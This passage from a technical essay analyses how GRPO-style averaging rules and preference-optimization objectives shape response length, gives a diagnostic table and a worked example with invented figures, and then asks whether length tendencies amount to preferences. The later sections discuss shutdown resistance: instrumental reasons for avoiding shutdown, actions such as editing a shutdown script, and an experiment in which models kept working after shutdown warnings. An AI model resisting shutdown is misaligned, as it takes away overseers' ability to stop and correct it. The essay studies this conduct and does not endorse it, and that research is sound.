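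Their third theorem compares two correct responses that have the same advantage but different lengths. Under similar conditions, the first token of the shorter response gets the larger gradient, and they conclude that GRPO favours concise answers. The result depends on the ratio of the two lengths, which appears because GRPO divides each response's loss by its length. The ratio would disappear under Dr. GRPO, which divides by a constant instead.

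The theorem also covers only successful responses. Suppose one opening leads to 200-token solutions and another to 400-token solutions, and each works half the time. The short opening gets twice the reinforcement when it succeeds but also twice the penalty when it fails, so dividing by length gives it no advantage on average. As with stopping, the bias arises only if there is a point in the text where the model can already predict whether the attempt will succeed.

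### Practical advice that points the other way

Verma's handbook, which draws on the author's own training runs, recommends the opposite of Dr. GRPO. If responses get longer while accuracy stays flat, it advises switching from averaging over all tokens to averaging within each response and then across responses. This is GRPO's original rule, which Dr. GRPO was designed to replace.

Per-token averaging applies the full penalty to every token of a wrong answer, however long the answer is. The penalty per token shrinks with length only under the rule that Verma recommends. In the handbook, Verma mistakenly attributes this bias to per-token averaging, writing that it spreads a long wrong answer's penalty thinly over many tokens. An earlier chapter describes the problem correctly and credits Dr. GRPO with preventing a wrong answer from diluting its penalty "by rambling".

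If responses are growing because long ones earn more reward, averaging within each response still slows the growth by reducing the influence of long successes. Changing the reward would be more direct, though, because the reward creates the incentive. In Huang, Zeng and colleagues' tests, per-response averaging also gave better final accuracy than per-token averaging in three of four settings. But if the growth is mostly in wrong responses, per-response averaging would probably make it worse. A developer can check this first by plotting the lengths of right and wrong responses separately.

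Verma also warns that "token-level loss" means different things in different papers and programs, and advises developers to find out which rule their trainer uses. This is sound advice, since descriptions of even a single library differ. In March 2025, Liu, Chen and colleagues listed verl, a widely used training library, among the programs that divide by response length, while Huang, Zeng and colleagues describe averaging over all tokens as its default in 2026.

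An auditor can test whether a program divides each response's loss by that response's own length. The auditor gives the loss function two responses of 10 and 400 tokens with the same advantage, and compares the gradient for the log-probability of one token in each. A gradient 40 times as large in the shorter response means the program does divide this way, and equal gradients mean it doesn't. The auditor can then distinguish DAPO's rule from Dr. GRPO's by extending the second response to 800 tokens, which reduces the gradients in the first response under DAPO but leaves them unchanged under Dr. GRPO.

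### Length normalization in preference optimization

The same choice between sums and averages arose earlier in direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. DPO trains a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model or any sampling. It starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Solving that formula for the reward gives

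R = β × log(probability under the model / probability under the reference) + a constant for the prompt.

DPO substitutes this expression into the reward-model loss, so training raises the preferred response's log ratio relative to the rejected response's. Both log ratios are sums over tokens.

In the constant-p model, a pair whose preferred response has n₁ tokens and whose rejected response has n₂ pushes the stop logit in proportion to

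(1 − n₁p) − (1 − n₂p) = p × (n₂ − n₁).

DPO therefore teaches the model to write more whenever the longer response wins, as it usually does in preference data.

*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) drops the reference model and scores a response by β times its average log-probability per token. It also requires the preferred response to win by a fixed margin. The push is then proportional to

(1/n₁ − p) − (1/n₂ − p) = 1/n₁ − 1/n₂.

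This has the same sign as DPO's push, so a model trained with length normalization can still learn to write more when longer responses win. Length normalization changes how strong each pair's push is. Suppose a 20-token response beats a 10-token one in one pair, and a 400-token response beats a 200-token one in another. At p = 0.01, the second pair's push is 20 times as strong as the first's under DPO (−2 compared with −0.1) and one-twentieth as strong under SimPO (−0.0025 compared with −0.05).

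SimPO needs the normalization mainly because it has no reference model. If each token has a log-probability of about −1, a 400-token response totals about −400 and a 200-token response about −200. With summed scores, the loss would be large for every pair with a longer winner and close to zero for nearly every other pair, so training would concentrate on the pairs that favour length. Meng and colleagues found that without normalization the model wrote long, repetitive text. *RainbowPO*, which combined components of several such methods later in 2024, kept length normalization.

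Park, Rafailov and colleagues proposed length-regularized DPO in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024). The method keeps DPO's sums over tokens but subtracts a penalty of α per token from the objective, which adds α × (n₁ − n₂) to the predicted margin between the two responses. If the longer response won, this term already accounts for part of the preference, so the pair has less influence on the model.

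Suppose the longer response wins 60% of pairs and is always 100 tokens longer. With α = 0.0041, the pairs where it won start with a weight of 0.4, and the pairs where it lost start with a weight of 0.6. Each group's share of the pairs times its weight is 0.24, so the initial pushes toward longer and shorter responses cancel. The correction of 0.41 points for 100 tokens is log(0.6 / 0.4), the same bonus that a reward model would learn from these pairs if its only input were which response was longer.

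In these methods, the treatment of length is part of the objective, not an error in estimating some other gradient. GSPO later used the same average log-probability for its ratio, but there the reward had already defined the objective. The factor of 1/n therefore biases GSPO's update, which is why LUSPO cancels it.

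## Finding the cause when responses grow or shrink

Average response length can rise because all responses get longer, because only the failed ones do, or because the program starts sampling harder problems. A graph of the average looks the same in all three cases. Logging a few other quantities rules out some explanations, and changing one setting at a time can usually distinguish between the rest. The auditor must also check whether the extra length improves accuracy, because growth that helps the model solve problems doesn't need fixing.

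### What to log

The average length is

accuracy × (mean length of right responses) + (1 − accuracy) × (mean length of wrong responses),

so it can move when neither mean does. If right responses average 1,000 tokens and wrong ones 3,000, raising accuracy from 50% to 70% lowers the average from 2,000 to 1,600. Logging the two means separately, on a fixed set of problems, reveals this. The truncated share belongs beside them, because the log counts a truncated response only up to the limit and so understates growth.

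To track the stop probability (the probability of EOS), the auditor saves some right and wrong responses before training and marks fixed points in them, such as the end of a draft or final answer. The auditor then measures each later checkpoint's stop probability at those points. Because the text stays the same, any change comes from the model. If responses have doubled in length but the stop probability after a final answer is still 0.9, the growth comes from what the model writes before it answers.

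Accuracy at matched length compares two checkpoints on the same problems, using only responses of similar length. Without this comparison, it can be hard to tell whether a training method is better or merely produces longer answers. *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that one model's answers averaged 3,275 tokens after training with the paper's new method and 1,208 after training with GRPO. The two largest gains in accuracy came in runs where GRPO's answers were unusually short. According to the paper, separating the method's effect from the effect of length would take a length-matched or longer-trained GRPO baseline.

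It also helps to check the logging code, which can make responses look shorter than they are. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, tried a method that samples 16 responses per prompt and trains on the 8 shortest. Early in training, its responses seemed shorter than the baseline's, but only because the program averaged the lengths after discarding the longer half.

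### What each cause predicts

The table lists the patterns that the mechanisms in earlier sections should produce. The directions reverse if the reward model penalizes length or if the reward per token is positive.

| Cause | Right and wrong responses | Stop probability in saved texts | Accuracy | Change to try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model that favors length | Both grow | Falls, even after complete answers | Reward rises, but quality at matched length does not | Correct the reward model and keep the update |
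| Charge per token | Both shrink | Rises in most places | Falls first on long, hard problems | Set the charge to zero |
| Value-model error | Both shrink if the value model undervalues unfinished text, and grow if it overvalues it | Changes early, then settles as predictions improve | Falls if responses become too short | Pretrain the value model, or set the policy's λ to 1 |
| Averaging within each response | Wrong ones grow, right ones shrink or stay the same | Falls mainly in failing attempts | Changes little | Divide by a constant |
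| Real benefit from longer reasoning | Right ones grow | Falls where the work is unfinished, stays high after a finished answer | Rises, and drops again if the model must answer at its old length | Cap the length |

Several causes can act at once, so a matching pattern only suggests which setting to change first. In one such test, Liu, Yin and colleagues trained the same image-reading model twice, changing only the loss function. Responses grew with GRPO and shrank with GSPO.

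*Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) compares response lengths under different rewards. With a reward for the outcome alone, responses shrank almost to nothing. The full method adds a reward for good reasoning steps and a length penalty, and it kept length stable. Removing only the penalty made responses grow indefinitely, which suggests that the reward for reasoning steps encouraged longer responses.

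Some causes are not in the table. In a preliminary experiment, Nohara and colleagues sampled responses to 512 prompts at a time and split them across 16 successive updates. Responses became shorter and test scores fell. When they sampled responses to 64 prompts at a time and made a single update, responses grew steadily longer and scores did not fall. They attribute the difference to updating on outdated samples, although the number of prompts per update also changed, from 32 to 64.

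### How growth can be earned

Tsilivis and colleagues give the clearest account of useful growth in response length. Their main experiment uses the same multiplication task as their length-penalty runs, but with 50 numbers and no medium answers. A quarter of the training examples have long answers, and the rest give only the result. The models again learn the long answers but guess the short ones, getting half of them right. About a quarter of their sampled answers are long, as in the training data.

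Now suppose training keeps only the right answers and imitates them. If a share p of answers is long, the long share among right answers is

p / (p + (1 − p)/2) = 2p / (1 + p).

The odds of a long answer double in every round. Starting from 1%, six rounds bring the share to 39%.

The change is visible in the stop probability. A long answer begins with the first number, and a short guess has a 50% chance of being that same token. After that token, the model can either stop, which makes the answer a guess, or go on to the next product. If p is the probability of a long answer, the stop probability at this point is (1 − p)/(1 + p), which is 0.6 when p is 0.25 and 0.43 one round later, when p is 0.4. Once p passes one third, continuing is more probable than stopping, so a model that always picks its most probable token switches from guessing to giving full, correct answers. In the experiments,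 accuracy rose from 50% to 100% after very little reinforcement learning, while answers grew from 1 token to 50.

Tsilivis and colleagues prove this for a simpler linear model and observe similar behavior in transformers that multiply five-digit numbers. They also fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on grade-school problems, only 5% of which came with worked solutions. With reinforcement learning, it soon matched the accuracy of a model trained on worked solutions for every problem, and its responses became longer. They conclude that such growth is "a bona fide learning phenomenon".

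The argument holds only if the model has already learned to produce correct long answers. When reinforcement learning began too early, responses sometimes grew even though the model never learned the task, so growth alone doesn't prove that a model is learning.

The example also shows that matched-length comparisons can miss a benefit of longer answers. Long answers are always right and short ones are right half the time, both before and after reinforcement learning, so accuracy at each length stays the same. The whole gain comes from writing more long answers. Capping length would reveal the benefit, because it would force the model back to guessing.

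### The "aha moment"

When DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, responses grew longer and the model began to question its own work in phrases such as "let's try again". Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*, found such phrases in most of the base models they tested, before any reinforcement learning, although many people had taken their appearance in R1-Zero as the sudden emergence of a new skill. Many of the base models' self-checks did not lead to a right answer.

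They then trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO on Countdown, an arithmetic game. A response earned 0 if the scoring program could not find an answer in it, 0.1 if the answer was readable but wrong, and 1 if it was right. Average length fell sharply and then surged. Splitting the responses by reward explained both changes. Until step 88, the model mostly learned to finish within the length limit and format its answer, which made long failed responses less common. After that, it gained reward by making more attempts at each problem, and correct responses grew longer.

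Liu, Chen and colleagues conclude that responses grew because training optimized the reward, not because self-reflection emerged. In a second run, on MATH problems, the number of self-reflection phrases did not track response length either. These findings count against the idea of a sudden new skill, but they fit the account by Tsilivis and colleagues, since in both accounts responses grow because longer attempts succeed more often. The Countdown model also wrote more useless retries, which the researchers describe as a side effect. A month later, the same group argued that GRPO's averaging rule may have contributed to those retries.

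### Why wrong responses are longer

Fatemi and colleagues offer what looks like strong evidence against long responses. The table gives mean tokens for right and wrong responses.

| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | MMLU-STEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 3,518 / 11,519 | 7,462 / 14,269 | 1,577 / 3,431 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 3,204 / 10,436 | 6,953 / 14,576 | 818 / 1,377 |
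| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 477 / 815 | 779 / 989 | 382 / 460 |
| Phi-4 | 529 / 1,107 | 932 / 1,333 | 383 / 406 |

Wrong responses are longer in all twelve comparisons, but each figure pools easy and hard problems, and that alone can produce such a gap. Suppose a model always writes 1,000 tokens on an easy problem, where it is right 90% of the time, and 5,000 on a hard one, where it is right 10% of the time. Its right responses average 1,400 tokens and its wrong ones 4,600, even though length has no effect on accuracy for either problem.

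Difficulty lengthens responses even when the model makes no mistakes. In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, Su, Healey and colleagues (2025) sampled ten responses per question from two 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning models. One model averaged 1,691 tokens on MATH questions that both models solved every time, and 2,833 on questions that only it solved every time. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) also found that responses get longer as the official difficulty level of MATH-500 problems rises.

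Difficulty only partly explains why wrong responses are longer. *ShorterBetter* (2025) compared right and wrong responses to the same problem, using the two DeepSeek models in the table. Wrong responses were still longer, by 5,541 tokens for the smaller model and 5,910 for the larger. Truncation probably accounts for some of this gap, but *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that longer responses were more often wrong even when they ended well short of the limit.

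Even if the wrong responses to a problem are longer than the right ones, that doesn't show that length causes errors, because a model may keep writing when it hasn't found a convincing answer. Accuracy also doesn't fall steadily as responses get longer. When Su and colleagues ranked the ten responses to each question by length, accuracy peaked at the second or fourth shortest in three of four combinations of model and dataset, and at the shortest in the other. According to *To Think or Not to Think* (2026), length matters mainly for questions that a model sometimes gets right, and accuracy on those questions is highest near or slightly below the average length of the right responses.

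Interrupting a response gives better evidence about cause. In *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) stopped a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model at successive points in its reasoning and made it answer immediately. They split the reasoning into segments at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". Accuracy improved steadily with each segment in responses that had 6 to 10 of them, but in responses with 41 to 45, further reasoning often did not help and sometimes made the answer worse.

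### Growth despite a negative correlation

It would be convenient if the gap between right and wrong lengths predicted the direction of training. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff*, derive such a rule for GRPO with equal weight per token. They add up the advantages of all ordinary tokens in a group and subtract those of the EOS tokens. The result is

N × σ × (mean length of right responses − mean length of wrong responses),

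where N is the number of responses and σ is the standard deviation of their rewards. Responses should therefore grow only if the right ones are longer. The derivation assumes that every response contains EOS, so truncation breaks it. It also treats every ordinary token as an equal push against stopping.

Lin, Fang and Yan (2026), in *Steepest Paths First*, found that the correlation between length and correctness does not always predict whether responses will grow or shrink. They trained Qwen3-0.6B on MATH problems with a prompt that suppresses its usual reasoning. Among responses to the same problem, longer ones were on average less likely to be right, yet the mean length rose from 585 tokens to more than 2,000 in 40 steps. When the prompt instead asked for a direct answer within 32 tokens, the correlation was also negative, but responses shrank from 29 tokens to 8.

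Their explanation is that the network's output is far more sensitive to weight changes in some directions than in others, and training moves fastest along the sensitive ones. Suppose the covariance between length and reward is +0.001 along a direction with a sensitivity of 100, and −0.005 along the rest, with a sensitivity of 1. The total covariance is −0.004, but the push on length is 100 × 0.001 − 1 × 0.005 = +0.095. The constant-p model has only one direction, so it can't show this effect.

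In Qwen3-0.6B, the most sensitive direction controlled how much working the model wrote before answering. Lin and colleagues shifted the weights along this direction without reinforcement learning, using a trained checkpoint only to choose the size of the step. Accuracy on new problems rose by 13.8 points and responses became 4.2 times as long, even though longer responses were less often right among responses to the same prompt. The shift may also have improved the reasoning in other ways, so the gain can't be attributed to length alone.

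In one training run, most of the growth in response length was over by step 20. From then until step 100, accuracy rose another 7.9 points while the mean length stayed between 2,400 and 2,900 tokens, so a rising average length can't explain the later gain.

### An optimal length

Nohara and colleagues trained three small models with several kinds of length control at different strengths. On most benchmarks, accuracy rose with average length up to a point, then levelled off or fell. For Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024, the best run reached 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per response, while the run without a penalty reached 19.5% with more than 12,000. For the DeepSeek model, doubling the test limit to 64,000 tokens did not change the pattern, so truncation does not explain it there. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) also reports settings where rescaled rewards made responses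 both shorter and more accurate than GRPO's, which suggests that some of the growth under GRPO does not improve accuracy.

The best response length depends on how people use the model and how difficult the problems are. Nohara and colleagues sampled many answers to each problem and checked whether the most frequent one was right. Longer reasoning made this answer right more often, even where individual answers became less accurate because more of them differed from it. Someone who takes a majority vote might therefore want longer responses than someone who reads a single answer. On AIME 2025, the hardest of the study's mathematics benchmarks, the two Qwen3 models kept improving up to the greatest lengths tested.

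They also tracked the gap between right and wrong lengths during training, defined as

(mean length of right responses − mean length of wrong responses) / overall mean length.

On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, this became strongly negative under GRPO's original averaging rule and under DRPO, a method that also divides by each response's length. The runs used the same training problems, so the mix of problems alone can't explain why these two algorithms differed from the others. The pattern matches the bias from averaging within each response. The DeepSeek model trained stably under both methods. Its responses to a given prompt varied much less in length, with a standard deviation of 45% of the mean compared with 110% for the Qwen model, so dividing by length distorted their weights less.

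### Runs that only fluctuate

Sometimes response length has no lasting trend to explain. Qu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on AIME problems, using GRPO and a method of their own that also rewards progress during the response. With both methods, length rose at first and then oscillated around 5,000 tokens. Average accuracy on five benchmarks still improved, by 0.5 points with GRPO and 1.4 with their method, whereas adding a length penalty lowered it by 3.7. They also point to an earlier phase of the same model's training, when performance rose while responses got shorter. Before looking for a cause, an auditor should repeat the run with another random seed and check that the change in length is larger than the difference between the two runs.

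### A worked diagnosis

The figures in this example are invented. A team trains a model on mathematics with GRPO and a verifiable reward, and average response length rises by 39% between steps 100 and 400.

| | Step 100 | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 60% |
| Mean length, right responses | 800 | 820 |
| Mean length, wrong responses | 1,400 | 2,600 |
| Mean length, all responses | 1,100 | 1,532 |
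| Truncated share | 1% | 3% |
| Stop probability after the final answer, saved right texts | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Stop probability after the final answer, saved wrong texts | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Nearly all the growth is in wrong responses. If accuracy had stayed at its original 50%, longer wrong responses would have added 600 tokens to the average and longer correct ones 10. The rise in accuracy lowered the average by 178 tokens because correct responses are shorter.

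The run has no reward model, per-token penalty or value model, so the remaining possible causes are the averaging rule, a real benefit from longer attempts, and a change in which problems the model fails. To test the last cause, the team looks only at problems that had both right and wrong responses at both checkpoints. There, wrong responses grew from 1,400 tokens to 2,400, so the change in failed problems explains perhaps 200 of the 1,200 extra tokens. The stop probability fell only in wrong responses, which points to the averaging rule.

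To test this, the team restarts from step 100 and divides by a constant instead of by each response's length, adjusting the learning rate so that the first updates are about as large as before. It runs both rules with three random seeds. At step 400, wrong responses average 2,600 tokens under the original rule and 1,600 under the new one, with 60% accuracy under both. The original rule therefore made wrong responses about 1,000 tokens longer without improving accuracy. If accuracy had reached only 54% under the new rule, the longer wrong responses would have been helping the model learn, and the team would have had a reason to keep the original rule.

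## What would make a length tendency a preference

GRPO's averaging rule can make a model's wrong answers longer even though long answers earn no extra reward. Liu, Chen and colleagues write that the model comes to "prefer lengthier responses among incorrect ones". The word "prefer" is harmless as shorthand for a change in probabilities, but it matters when someone wants to predict what the model will do elsewhere. A model that has only learned to stop late in certain texts should behave normally in other settings, whereas one that wants to continue might act on that desire in situations training never covered, such as an attempt to switch it off.

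### Three endings

A response ends when the model produces EOS. The model can write again as soon as the user sends another message.

An agent's task can take many responses. The agent program calls the model, carries out the action in its response (such as running code), adds the result to the text and calls the model again, usually until a response marks the task as finished. A task can therefore get longer even as its responses get shorter. An agent that needs 20 responses of 300 tokens writes 6,000 tokens. If a length penalty cuts its responses to 200 tokens but it then needs 40 of them, it writes 8,000 tokens and runs for longer.

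Shutdown is different because someone else imposes it, by stopping the program or withdrawing access to the model. No stop probability governs it, so the model can influence it only through actions, such as editing a shutdown script or persuading an operator to wait. (The division isn't perfectly clean. A length limit can impose the end of a response, and an agent with the right permissions can shut itself down.)

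A tendency in response length can carry over to tasks fairly directly, because the message that ends a task is itself a response and may resemble the final answers seen in training. It would carry over to shutdown only if the model connected shutdown with ending a response, either through a general concept of ending that affects its choices or by working out that shutdown would prevent something it is trying to do.

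Training a model on single responses with a length penalty can't show whether it has learned to write less, to finish tasks sooner or to seek to end its own operation, because the response, the task and the episode all end at the same token. Distinguishing these possibilities requires a setting where the three endings occur at different times.

### Reliable choice

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) defines preference by behavior alone. An agent prefers X to Y if and only if it would deterministically choose X over Y, and it lacks a preference if it would choose between them stochastically. Thornley uses "preference" as a technical term and does not claim that preference in the ordinary sense is only behavior. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) list other things the word could involve, such as feeling happier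 about X or judging it better. They keep to behavior because it is what matters for shutdown, and they argue that their definition fits ordinary usage because we tend to think that a person who picks X only 60% of the time lacks a preference.

In the worked diagnosis, the mathematics model's wrong answers grew from 1,400 to 2,600 tokens over 300 training steps, and its probability of stopping after a wrong final answer fell from 0.85 to 0.50. The model chose stochastically at that point in the text both before and after the change, so by Thornley's definition it never had a preference there, and training only changed how likely it was to stop.

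This result depends on how an auditor describes the options. Suppose an answer contains ten places where the stop probability is 0.5. The choice at each place is random, but the model will pass all ten only once in about 1,000 answers, so the choice between stopping somewhere in this stretch and continuing past it is almost deterministic.

Whether a model always stops at a given point also depends on the sampler. Most sampling programs have a temperature setting, and lowering it makes probable tokens more probable without changing the network. If EOS has a probability of 0.6 and its only competitor has 0.4, a temperature of 0.2 raises the 0.6 to 0.88, and a temperature of zero makes the model stop every time. At ordinary temperatures, no token has a probability of exactly 1, so an auditor needs a threshold, such as 95%, or a graded measure.

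A fairer test would offer the model an explicit choice, for example between a form with room for 500 tokens and one with room for 5,000, on problems it can't solve. The biased update never trained the model on such a choice. If it picked the two forms about equally often but still rambled when given room, the longer answers would reflect how it writes, and its choices would show no preference between lengths.

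### Willingness to pay

In one of Thornley's examples, a customer gets a free ice cream, and the spin of a wheel decides the flavor. The seller offers to bias the wheel for a dollar. A customer with no preference among the flavors won't pay. Thornley expects competent agents to behave the same way and never give anything up to shift probability between options when they have no preference among them. Thornley and colleagues compare an agent that did so to a person who freely decides to settle something by tossing a coin and then spends money to bias the coin.

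By a second standard, an agent prefers longer responses if it gives up something else it pursues in order to write more. This standard is harder to meet by accident than reliably choosing longer responses, which could come from a tie-breaking habit that disappears as soon as the agent has to give something up.

The mathematics model doesn't meet this standard, because it gave up nothing to produce longer answers. The averaging rule accounted for about 1,000 of the 1,200 tokens by which its wrong answers grew. Accuracy was 60% with or without those 1,000 tokens, and the reward didn't penalize them. The training run therefore can't show what the model would have given up for extra length.

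An auditor also cannot assume that a loss to the developer is a loss to the model. When Mittal and colleagues rewarded a model for the log-probability of its responses, it learned to stop early and its accuracy collapsed. That reward gave the model no reason to pursue accuracy, so it would be wrong to say that it sacrificed accuracy for brevity.

An auditor could test how much the mathematics model values length by penalizing long answers. Suppose the prompt promises 10 points for a right answer and announces a penalty for any answer over 1,000 tokens. If the model exceeds the limit in 60% of its failed attempts whether the penalty is 1 point or 20, its length doesn't respond to the penalty, which suggests a habit. If the share falls from 60% to 5% as the penalty rises, the model is trading length against points in some fashion, though the pattern might still come from a habit that a sternly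 worded prompt partly suppresses. The evidence would be stronger if the model gave up points for length in an unfamiliar way, such as by trading them for a higher token limit.

### Internal tracking of length

A third standard is that the model should internally represent how much it has left to write, or the prospect of ending, and that this representation should guide its choices in more than one context.

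Researchers noticed early that predicting EOS makes networks keep track of length. In *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020) trained pairs of small networks on the same data, one with EOS at the end of each example and one without. In one task, the networks had to close nested brackets in strings ten times longer than any in training. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the networks trained with EOS scored 0.60 to 0.68, and those trained without it scored 0.86 to 0.98.

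Plots of the networks' internal states suggested why. The states formed clusters according to which brackets were open. In the network trained with EOS, each cluster stretched out by position in the string, forming what Newman and colleagues call a length manifold. On very long strings, the states piled up at the tips of the clusters or left them entirely. In a second task, translating commands into sequences of actions, the states got stuck in what the researchers call a length attractor once EOS became the most probable token.

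The networks trained without EOS also tracked length to some extent, and leaving out EOS made no consistent difference on German-to-English translation. The experiments therefore show that EOS training can strengthen position tracking, at least in small networks on artificial tasks. A network that tracks how much it has written does not necessarily estimate how much it has left to write.

Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) looked for that estimate directly in *How Much is Left?*. They trained linear probes, which are weighted sums of a model's internal activations, to predict the number of tokens remaining before EOS. They used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and seven datasets. The table gives the average error, in tokens, for Llama 3.1 on grade-school mathematics problems.

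| Prediction | Total length, predicted from the prompt | Remaining length, predicted at every token |
|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 58.7 | 70.2 |
| Formula using only the prompt's length and wording | 50.5 | – |
| Probe at the end of the prompt, then counting down | 42.3 | 44.0 |
| Probe at every token | – | 36.6 |

No prediction from the prompt alone could be perfect, because ten answers to the same prompt differed from their typical length by about 35 tokens on average. The prompt's surface features alone gave about half of the first probe's improvement over the constant guess. The probe that read every token did better than the countdown, so the activations contain new information about length as the response develops. *Predicting LLM Output Length via Entropy-Guided Representations* (2026) also concludes that a model's hidden states contain enough information to predict output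 length.

In answers from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the probe's estimate rose by 73 tokens on average at the word "Wait" and fell by 0.7 at similar positions elsewhere. The rise may reflect a signal inside the model that more work was coming, or the probe may simply have learned to add tokens whenever that word appears. Merzouk and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

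Merzouk and colleagues also moved Llama's activations along the probe's direction at one layer during generation, which changed the mean response length from 227 tokens to between 155 and 283. However, they chose that layer after trying three, and they didn't compare the effect with that of a random direction. The result shows that intervening along this direction can control length but, as they acknowledge, it doesn't show that the model uses the estimate without intervention.

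The same gap would appear with the mathematics model. After the biased training, signs of failure predict a long answer, so a newly trained probe would estimate more remaining tokens in failing attempts even if the model had only a habit of continuing after certain phrases. For the bias to work, the model must recognize that an attempt is going badly, but it doesn't need to represent length. A more informative test would remove the probe's direction from the activations and check whether wrong answers shrink to about 1,600 tokens, their average when the team divided by a constant. If they did, and the same edit changed which form the model picked in the choice between 500 and 5,000 tokens, the case for a preference would be much stronger.

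### Selection for preferences

The main argument that length incentives produce preferences is that training selects for such preferences. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) treats a model as a collection of cognitive patterns, meaning computations that influence its actions. Training strengthens the patterns that lead to rewarded actions, so a pattern that seeks something closely correlated with reward will tend to gain influence. The discussion below the essay includes a length penalty as an example of this selection.

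Suppose a developer penalizes every token on a wide range of tasks. The model could learn a separate habit for each task, such as leaving the recap out of a proof or the pleasantries out of an email, but it would have no habit for an unfamiliar task. A general tendency to identify the shorter continuation and favor it would get more reward on that task immediately, so training would strengthen it. Mallen and Shlegeris give this reason for expecting general motivations to outcompete sets of narrow habits. They add that a set of narrow habits may be enough if training offers only a few kinds of incentive.

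Their "motivations" also include things most people wouldn't call preferences, such as the idea that code should have a closing bracket after an opening one. A rote tendency to stop after a boxed answer would also count.

The argument is weaker for the mathematics model than for a model trained with a penalty per token. GRPO's division by length makes wrong answers longer but pushes right answers to be shorter. A general preference for length would lengthen both, and the update would work against it whenever the model answered correctly. The update instead favors continuing when an attempt is going badly and stopping promptly when it is going well. That could be an oddly specific preference, but a habit triggered by signs of failure is a simpler explanation.

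### Reward as reinforcement

Alex Turner makes the opposing argument in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), which concerns policy gradient methods such as PPO. On Turner's account, reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and the trained agent need not aim at reward. If a robot gets reward for putting trash in a can, training strengthens the computations that recognize trash and move the arm. The robot may later learn that a button produces the reward, but training has not reinforced pressing it.

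Turner argues that even if training selects for agents with high reward, this doesn't guarantee an agent that pursues reward. Evolution selected for genetic fitness, but people mostly don't try to maximize theirs. Selecting for reward also selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies it. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, training can't distinguish agents that seek the goal from agents that seek red things.

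A per-token penalty selects equally for a preference for short responses and for many local changes that happen to shorten them. The update only changes token probabilities in the contexts the model visited. The model may become more likely to produce EOS after a finished answer without aiming for brevity, much as a person may end emails with "Best" out of habit.

Turner's argument is mainly about reward, however, and a preference for brevity is not a preference for reward. Turner even predicts that agents will come to pursue things that accompanied reward in the past, as the robot comes to pursue tidied trash. Under a per-token penalty, brevity is one of those things. Language models also start reinforcement learning with a working concept of length that training can reinforce, since they can follow a request for 100 words. Turner notes that pretraining changes the starting point in ways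 not yet analyzed.

Both arguments allow either outcome. They differ over which computations an update strengthens in a particular network, and response lengths can't settle that. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* makes a similar point about reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in its scoring. The same behavior could come from seeking reward, from seeking apparent success or from a mix of narrower motives. For the mathematics model, habit is the better default explanation, because all the evidence is stop probabilities in one kind of text. A per-token penalty across many tasks makes a real preference more likely, but researchers would still need to test for one.

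### Wanting length and wanting what it makes possible

A model that reliably chooses longer responses, even when it must give up something else to do so, may still not prefer length for its own sake. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy distinguish terminal goals, which are ends in themselves, from instrumental goals, which are means to an end, and observe that reward functions often mix the two. A reward model with a length bonus is an example, because it rewards length itself when the annotators wanted thorough answers, which were usually longer.

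The trained model may have the same two kinds of reason. If 100 more tokens of checking would raise its chance of a right answer, it can continue only for accuracy. An auditor can separate the two by removing the benefit of continuing, for example with a prompt stating that the answer has already been graded and that nobody will read anything further. A model that was continuing for accuracy should stop if it believes the prompt, while one that prefers length for its own sake should continue. Habit could also keep a model writing, so the auditor would need to combine this test with the others.

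The instrumental reason for avoiding shutdown is much better known than any terminal one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes a small environment where an agent's first move takes it into one of two rooms or into permanent shutdown. Only the rooms leave further options open, so agents with many different goals would tend to avoid shutdown, whether or not they value a long existence.

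Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that this argument shows as much as its proponents think. An agent may have several goals, and respect for people's wishes could outweigh the usefulness of staying on. Thorstad also discusses an experiment in which some models, told to complete a task, kept solving problems after being warned that they would be shut down. In a follow-up, explaining either how to comply or why the shutdown was happening eliminated the resistance in three leading models. That looks more like a preference for finishing the task, or confusion about the instructions, than a preference for continuing to run.

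### Why Thornley wants agents without preferences between lengths

Thornley's proposal deals with the instrumental reason by changing what agents compare. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in an agent's operation up to shutdown, roughly its "life", and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. Under Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), an agent

- has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length;
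- lacks a preference between every pair of trajectories of different lengths.

An agent that preferred longer trajectories might resist shutdown. Preferring shorter ones is also unsafe, because the agent might seek shutdown, and Thornley and colleagues point out that it could do this by deliberately behaving badly. Exact indifference is fragile, because if the agent values a long and a short trajectory equally, the slightest improvement to the long one makes the agent prefer it.

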